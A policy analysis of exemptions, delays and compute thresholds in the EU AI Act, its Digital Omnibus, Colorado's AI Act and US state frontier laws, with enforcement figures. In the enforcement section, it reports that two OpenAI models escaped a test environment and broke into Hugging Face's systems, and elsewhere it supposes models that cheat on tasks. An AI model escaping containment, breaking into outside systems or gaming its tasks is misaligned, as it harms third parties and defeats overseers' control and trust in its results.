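The Omnibus also changes the definition of a safety component, which could ease obligations for every sector, including those that failed to leave Section A. The old definition covered a part that "fulfils a safety function", or whose failure endangers people or property. The new one adds that a part has a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the manufacturer decides, is to prevent or reduce such risks. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control, with no bearing on safety, does not count.

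The definition would cover a lift sensor that stops the doors from closing on someone, but not software that predicts which floor the lift should wait at. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the change as a narrowing. The reason given in the recitals is that the old wording risked treating more systems as high-risk than their dangers justified.

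The change is smaller than it sounds because the second half of the old definition remains. An emergency brake still meets the definition if its failure would hurt people, even if the manufacturer calls it a comfort feature. Systems that make an accident slightly more likely without directly causing it, such as software that sets the pace of a production line, are harder to classify. The manufacturer judges these first, and its judgement may be the only one unless an accident or an inspection brings the system to an authority's attention.

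This loss of coverage is difficult to count because a company that concludes its product has no safety component does not appear on any list of exempt companies. A sector's move to another annex, by contrast, is on the public record.

### Later start dates

High-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside products. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the standards could again be missing when the duties are due to start.

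A second postponement is quite possible. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date. A company that has put off preparing can therefore hope for more delay, like the small American companies that waited out the Sarbanes-Oxley audit rule.

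The delay also lasts longer than the dates suggest. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a design before the start date can keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk rules until it changes the design significantly. If a lift company introduces an AI door sensor in July 2028 and sells 10,000 a year for five years, none of the 50,000 sensors has to comply, whereas all of them would have had to under the old date of August 2027. Each extra year of delay thus exempts the designs that companies launch that year, including units sold later, and gives companies a reason to launch early. The advantage is smaller for software that needs frequent updates, though the recitals do not specify how large an update counts as significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

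Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament and one of its two lead negotiators, has given two explanations for the delay. In *Ireland's digital moment*, an article published after the vote, McNamara (2026) traced the proposal to a "stark, practical crisis" over missing standards. IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* reports that at an earlier hearing he said many of the changes mirrored requests from large American technology companies, and wondered whether those requests lay behind some governments' calls for delay. Both explanations can be true, because companies that wanted a delay for other reasons could point to a real problem.

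### Duplicate rules or deregulation

Supporters of the machinery exclusion say it removes duplication, because a robot manufacturer would otherwise have had to satisfy two laws on the safety of the same machine and prepare two sets of documents. McNamara accepted that overlapping rules were a burden but warned that moving AI rules into product laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". His objection carries some weight because he was negotiating for the institution that wanted the exclusions.

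The Omnibus supports both sides. One recital says that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", because it covers AI-specific risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. It lists three provisions that already let manufacturers combine the Act's paperwork with their existing paperwork. Five recitals later, the text says that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps" and gives this as a reason to separate them, but it identifies no duty that appears in both. IndustriAll had asked the negotiators for evidence that the burden was disproportionate, and had asked whether anyone had assessed the effect on workers' safety. The Commission had skipped an impact assessment on the grounds that the Act's scope would not change, which was no longer true once machinery was taken out.

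Ståhl and Romani's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, puts the unions' case with the example of a forklift truck whose AI should brake when someone steps into its path. The AI fails to recognise a person who walks out from behind some boxes, but the driver stops in time. The system kept no record, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The AI Act would have required logs. Ståhl and Romani say the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent duties for AI, and they worry about the period until August 2028.

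Workers lost no existing protection, because the Act's high-risk duties had not started for any product. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get AI requirements on the same day as toys and lifts. The Machinery Regulation also applies from January 2027. It will require an outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning, though that phrase may not cover a model that stops learning before it goes on sale.

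The greater risks arise in 2028. If the Commission is late with the replacement rules for machinery, robot manufacturers will have no AI duties, even though medical device manufacturers will, because machinery has no fallback. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards, but most of those do not exist yet either. The replacement may also be incomplete even if it arrives on time. The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It does not mention the Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, one of which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system. That duty lapses for machinery unless national labour law contains something similar.

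"Removal of duplicate rules" is the right description for duties that the Commission copies into machinery law, and "deregulation" is right for those it leaves out. Once the Commission has written the machinery rules, anyone can compare them with the original duties to see which were copied.

### Governments exempt themselves

The exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act is broader than anything the machine builders won. The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor, and no replacement rules are due.

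No company had to lobby for the EU AI Act's national-security exclusion, because the governments that negotiated the Act also benefit from the exclusion. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for military purposes. In December 2022 the member states added defence and national security in the Council's position. Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the narrower wording, but the final Act follows the Council's. A government needs no payment to exempt itself, so the Grossman–Helpman model explains little in such a case. Defence contractors also benefit and may have welcomed the exclusion, but it would probably exist without them.

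The governments' legal argument rested on the EU's founding treaty, which says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Because of this clause, a law that regulated intelligence agencies directly might not have survived in court. The argument is weaker for private companies. In 2020 the EU's highest court held that EU privacy law can apply when a government orders telephone companies to hand over data, even if the purpose is national security. The treaty may therefore have allowed the EU to regulate firms that supply AI to security agencies, at least in part.

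The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to shops, the Act applies to the system. The Act also applies if an army's system later goes to the police, since law enforcement is not national security under the Act. This boundary can be hard to enforce. An agency that investigates both terrorism and ordinary crime has a reason to describe a system as a national-security tool, and secrecy makes the description difficult to challenge. The exclusion refers to AI systems, so the developer of a general-purpose model on the open market still has duties for the model even if a defence ministry is a customer.

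Article 2(3) is weak evidence for the second prediction because the exclusion benefits the government, whose aims automatically match its own. It is better evidence that lobbying is not the only source of large exemptions.

### Colorado's banks, insurers and hospitals

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, unlike the frontier laws, addressed discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance or medical care. Banks, insurers and health-care providers make many of these decisions, and the act gave each group its own exemption.

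A bank complied automatically if its regulators already had rules on high-risk AI that were at least "substantially equivalent" to the Colorado AI Act's. Those rules also had to require the bank to audit its systems for discrimination and correct what it found. The EU later took a similar approach in Article 2(13). The insurers' exemption was looser because it had no equivalence test. An insurer complied if it was subject to an earlier Colorado law on discriminatory data and algorithms. When Colorado's AI Act passed, the state's insurance commissioner had issued detailed rules under that earlier law only for life insurance. A car insurer could therefore have been exempt from the general law before its sector had detailed rules, much like a European machine builder today.

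The health-care exemption covered recommendations, such as a suggested treatment, that took effect only if a medical professional acted on them. This requirement gives patients some protection, but less if doctors approve most suggestions without much thought. Most of the Act's duties concerned high-risk systems, and the exemption applied only to recommendations that were not high-risk, so it removed few of them. The EU's open-source exemption similarly covered systems that had hardly any duties anyway.

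All three industries already had regulators, so they could argue that the law would duplicate existing regulation, which an ordinary employer or landlord could not. They were also well organised, and the final text cannot show which of these advantages mattered more. The equivalence test for banks suggests that legislators took the merits of the duplication argument seriously, because a bank that wanted only to escape the law would not have asked for such a test.

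The exemptions may have reduced opposition enough for the bill to pass, but they did not protect the law afterwards. Governor Jared Polis stated reservations when he signed it and asked legislators to revise it. Technology companies and employers, who were still covered, kept campaigning against it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start date from February to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the Act with a narrower law on automated decisions, which starts in January 2027 and relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Because the Act never took effect, no court or regulator had to decide whether a bank's existing rules were equivalent.

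## Measurements of what the exemptions leave uncovered

How much protection the public loses through an exemption depends on how many models and developers it frees, how dangerous they are, and what the missing duties would have achieved. Legislative histories don't measure this, though they can explain why the EU AI Act's direct duties apply to toy makers but not to machine builders.

An exemption can weaken a rule in three ways. The rule may cover fewer models or firms (coverage loss), cover the same ones but require less of them (duty loss), or impose the same duties later (delay).

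Suppose 20 developers together cause an expected $100 million of harm a year, and a safety rule would halve the harm from each developer it covers. Without exemptions, the rule prevents $50 million of harm a year. If legislators exempt the 15 smallest developers, who account for $6 million of the harm, the rule still prevents $47 million. Exempting three-quarters of the developers therefore reduces the harm prevented by only 6 percent.

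Now suppose legislators exempt one developer, a laboratory that has no revenue but has a very capable model and accounts for $60 million of the harm. The rule still covers 19 of the 20 developers but prevents only $20 million of harm a year. The table also includes a duty loss, in which legislators drop an audit and the rule reduces harm by 30 percent instead of 50 percent, and an 18-month delay.

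| Change to the rule | Developers exempt | Harm prevented per year | Protection lost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the 15 smallest developers | 15 | $47m | $30m |
| Exempt the most dangerous developer | 1 | $20m | $300m |
| Drop the audit for everyone | 0 | $30m | $200m |
| Start 18 months late | 0 | Nothing at first, then $50m | $75m |

Exempting the small developers for a decade is the mildest of these changes, but a count of exempt developers would make it look like the worst. The delay adds more than twice as much expected harm, and four consecutive delays would add as much as exempting the most dangerous developer. Researchers still have mostly counts to work with, because nobody can observe the expected harm from a particular developer.

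### Models above the thresholds

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates training compute when developers do not disclose it. Its mid-2025 list has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. There seems to be no newer total.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) reported that Epoch's count had jumped from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. This is probably a mistake, because the list of 33 models is much older than the supposed jump. Those models come from 12 developers, so the lower figure may have been a count of companies.

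Only two of the 33 models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American laws. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch considers the Claude estimate speculative and thinks the true figure was probably between 0.5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, so Claude Opus 4 may be below the American threshold. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list.

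These gaps reflect how Epoch estimates compute. Epoch can calculate a model's compute if the developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, or describes its chips. Otherwise, it often infers compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. More than a third of the 33 models have estimates between 1 and 2.2 × 10^25, so with errors of that size, many of them could actually be below the EU threshold.

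The list also overstates how many models the EU's strictest duties apply to as of December 2026. Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the duties bind only newer models, and there is no published total for those.

Forecasts can partly fill the gap. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning projected how much computing power the world would use for AI, assumed that developers would devote 40 percent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023.

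| Threshold | Forecast for end of 2025 (90% range) | Forecast for end of 2026 (90% range) | Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 33 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 |

The forecast of 45 models above the 10^25 threshold was on course at Epoch's last count. The number had risen from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 by the middle of 2025, nearly half the forecast increase.

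The forecast for 10^26 is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) also projected rapid growth, to about 30 models by the start of 2027 (10 in the cautious case and 80 in the aggressive one). But the largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is barely more than Grok-3 used in February 2025, although frontier training compute had been growing about fivefold a year. Epoch's central forecast also assumed that the number of notable models would grow by 18 percent a year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

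Developers may have slowed the growth of their training runs or stopped describing them. Stanford HAI found that the most capable systems are now the least transparent, and that companies increasingly withhold the parameter counts and dataset sizes that outsiders need to calculate compute.

### Developers above both American thresholds

Nobody appears to have published a count of developers that exceed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A reasonable guess for American companies is four or five: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and probably Meta. All five have enough revenue when their affiliates' revenue is included, so the only uncertainty is whether they all exceed the compute threshold.

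OpenAI's computing power illustrates why that doubt is small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 AI chips at the end of 2025. At the chip speed in the earlier cost example, that fleet could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 hours and 10^25 in just over three. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, when negotiators agreed on the EU threshold, would have needed more than two days to reach 10^25. No company would use all its chips for one training run, but routine projects can now reach a threshold that once indicated a major project.

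The revenue threshold seems to have exempted no developer publicly known to have passed 10^26 from the main duties. But Epoch's data leave out models that nobody has publicly revealed. The laboratories most likely to benefit from the threshold are those like Safe Superintelligence that have raised billions and sold almost nothing, and such a laboratory could pass 10^26 without being counted.

### Compute as a measure of danger

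Even a perfect count would matter only if models below the threshold were much less dangerous than those above it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must require large clusters of chips that authorities can monitor, and models below the threshold must remain harmless. The second condition matters more for the laws discussed here because they rely mainly on developers' own reports.

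Researchers were already arguing about compute thresholds in 2024. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) called compute the most suitable measure available because it correlates with capability, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it. Sara Hooker responded to the general enthusiasm for thresholds that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

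Heim and Koessler, like Hooker, considered compute an imperfect proxy, and they wanted to use it only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. The EU Act uses it roughly this way, since the Commission can also examine models below the threshold. The American state laws provide for no examination of models below 10^26 operations, so the filter is also the final decision, and Hooker's objection applies more strongly to them.

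Algorithmic progress is the simplest reason a compute threshold stops covering the capabilities it was meant to cover. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2026, too little for any of the American laws to apply. By 2029 it would take about 6 × 10^24 and fall below the EU threshold too. More developers could then afford to train a model with the capability that worried legislators, and none of them would cross a threshold by doing so.

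More compute also does not reliably produce more capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. One example does not refute the correlation between compute and capability across hundreds of models, but regulators use the threshold to compare models near the frontier, where differences in method can matter more than differences in size.

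*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that distillation also decouples a model's abilities in use from the original training run. The legal effect depends on how a law counts training compute. If a developer spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP training a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the total under the Commission's guidelines is about 2 × 10^26, far above the EU threshold. California's definition includes the original training run and later modifications but does not mention a teacher model, and New York removed its distillation clause before the law was final. The same small model could therefore be in the EU's top class but carry no duties in either state.

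### Compute spent when a model runs

Developers can also improve results without more training compute by letting a finished model do more work on each question. It can reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct answer, 50 attempts give a 92 percent chance of solving it.

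Run-time compute matters most where results are easy to check. A hacker can quickly see whether attack code works, but a person trying to design a pathogen cannot check 50 designs without laboratory work. Run-time compute may therefore increase the danger of cyberattacks more than the danger of biological weapons.

Early in the shift to reasoning models, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of training could lose their effectiveness just as the risk increased. The threshold rules that *Beyond Training* surveys still do not count run-time compute, which is quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the task. At those rates, work that costs $1,000 today would cost between about $1 and $111 a year from now.

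*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including run-time compute in any measure of performance. This is sensible for research but difficult to apply in legislation. A developer can add up its training compute before release, but run-time compute depends on how long users later have the model work on each problem, and one customer may use a thousand times more than another. Requiring developers to test each model at several levels of run-time compute would be more practical. It would not help with models below the threshold, because their developers have no duty to test.

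### Open-weight and lighter models

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones roughly determines how long a dangerous capability stays on servers where a company can monitor its use. Epoch AI (January 2026) described Chinese open-weight models as closing in on American models released only months before.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, gives similar results for 2025. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, from July 2025, scores 140.4, and the closed Grok-3 mini, from three months earlier, scores 140.7. The difference is well within the margin of error. But Grok-3 mini was one of xAI's smaller models, so Kimi K2 was further behind the best closed models.

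Those scores predate Kimi K3, so they do not measure the gap in December 2026. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a lag of three to eight months, which would fit the descriptions of recent open models, would equal a gap of roughly 4 to 9 points.

Kimi K2 also shows how capable a model can be below the EU threshold. Moonshot reported that the model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. An open model like this would avoid the strictest duties because of its training compute, whatever its licence. The open-source exemption would only exempt it from documentation duties as well.

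A model's behaviour matters as well as its capability, and a model trained with less compute does not necessarily behave better. Suppose a developer's flagship model cheats on 1 percent of its tasks, and another of its models, trained with a tenth of the compute, cheats on 20 percent. A compute threshold set between the two would exempt the one that cheats more often.

A test result like this would be a good reason not to assume that smaller models are safe, but it would be poor evidence about thresholds. If the cheaper model were also older, the difference might come from newer training methods rather than size. Cheating on a test task is also far less serious than causing a catastrophe, and a weak model that cheats often may do less damage than a powerful one that cheats rarely.

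### Weak rules without exemptions

A law can fail to protect people even from the developers it covers. The share of danger it removes is roughly the share that comes from covered developers, times the share of that danger their duties would remove under full compliance, times how fully they comply. With invented figures of 90, 40 and 50 percent, the law removes 18 percent of the danger. Abolishing every exemption would raise that to 20 percent, while raising compliance to 80 percent with the exemptions kept would raise it to 29 percent. Exemptions may therefore not be the first thing to fix.

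The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on August 24.

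The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch's 2025 list, and about one for every two models if Kumar and Manning's central forecast for the end of 2026 is right. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the staff to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). Kumar and Manning expect about 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, so even 160 staff would only restore the ratio to about one per model.

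Staff numbers are a crude measure, since a few good evaluators can learn a lot from one company's answers, and a dozen developers account for most of the work. But there are signs of strain. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. It also reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, so the delay affects oversight of hiring systems and medical devices more than oversight of frontier models.

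In the United States, small fines are a more obvious weakness. Suppose a developer promises a $3 million safety test in its framework and then skips it, with a one-in-four chance that California finds out. At the maximum of $1 million for one violation, the expected fine is $250,000. The fine would have to exceed $12 million for skipping the test to cost more, on average, than running it. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the cost of skipping it, and a developer might commit several violations at once. The EU's limit of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would allow a fine of €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

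Vague duties are harder to assess. California requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so a developer whose framework promises little is unlikely to violate it. In the EU, the vagueness partly favours the regulator. A company that wants its model removed from the systemic-risk class must show that the model presents no such risk, and pointing to safeguards is not enough. Technology's Legal Edge calls the criteria "qualitative and discretionary". A confident regulator could use that discretion to reject weak claims, but an understaffed one may find it easier to accept them.

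### Designation

The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is the most direct remedy for a threshold that misses dangerous models. According to Pinsent Masons, the factors it can consider include compute, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of registered users. A distilled model with modest training compute and millions of users could be designated.

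Such a model is hard to find because a provider must notify the Commission only when a model passes the compute threshold. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office cannot evaluate every general-purpose model and will tend to watch a few famous companies. Designation should therefore work well for a popular model from a known laboratory but poorly for a capable one from a company officials have never heard of.

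An external study for the Commission's research centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it. Reach is a good guide to harms such as bias, which grow with the number of people affected, but a poor one to catastrophic misuse, which may take only one user. Revenue is a rough measure of reach, so a revenue threshold would suit a law on bias better than it suits California's law on catastrophic risk.

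### Updating the threshold

The EU Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend them, for instance if algorithmic improvements make this necessary.

In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states that September on revising the threshold for "systemic" AI models (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had still not committed to a change. Most of the pressure is to raise it. On Epoch's 2025 list, raising it to 10^26 would have left two models with estimates above it.

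A threshold could instead move automatically. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their central forecast is 14 to 16 covered models a year through 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35, so a regulator could plan its staffing. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and only six of the 33 models on Epoch's list are estimated to have used that much compute.

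The rule has two drawbacks. Regulators would need to know the size of the largest training run, which developers increasingly keep secret. A model can also fall below the threshold when a competitor trains a bigger one, even if it is still dangerous. A moving threshold is a good way for a small staff to decide which models deserve the most attention, but it should supplement a fixed threshold for basic duties.

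### Expiry dates

An exemption with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it, so the firms that benefit have to organise to keep it and explain what has happened since they first received it. Usually the burden falls on the members of the public at risk, who have to organise to remove a permanent exemption.

Tariff exclusions expired unless renewed, and the USTR let three-quarters of them lapse. But firms that save a lot from an exemption are good at organising to keep it, and the delay for small companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became permanent after repeated extensions. Each renewal also gives well-connected firms another chance to lobby. An expiry date would be more useful with a condition attached. For example, legislators could let California's revenue threshold lapse after three years unless the state first published how many developers the threshold had exempted and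 how capable their models were. Small developers could fairly object that their future costs would be less certain, but three years is a long time in this industry.

### How much each device removes

The table rates each device on the evidence available in December 2026. "Large" and "small" describe how much a law leaves out, in models, duties or months, because nobody has measured the resulting harm.

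| Device | Kind of weakening | Size | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | Coverage loss | Small for flagship models; unknown for efficient smaller ones | 33 models above it in mid-2025; Kimi K2 well below |
| American threshold, 10^26 | Coverage loss | Large by model count in mid-2025; unknown now | Estimates above it for only 2 of those 33 models |
| $500m revenue threshold | Duty loss | Small among known developers; unknown for laboratories without products | No known developer above 10^26 appears to benefit |
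| EU open-source exemption | Duty loss | Small | Removes mainly documentation duties, and only below the top class |
| Machinery exclusion | Delay, possibly duty loss | Unknown | Replacement rules not yet written |
| National-security exclusion | Coverage loss | Unknown | No public count of the systems |
| Later start for high-risk duties | Delay | Large | 12 to 16 months, and longer for designs already on sale |

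Regulators could measure several of these unknowns with little effort. The AI Office can already require developers to disclose their training compute, and California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law by January 1, 2027. Each could publish a yearly count of the developers and models above and below its thresholds without any company having to publicly reveal the size of a particular training run.
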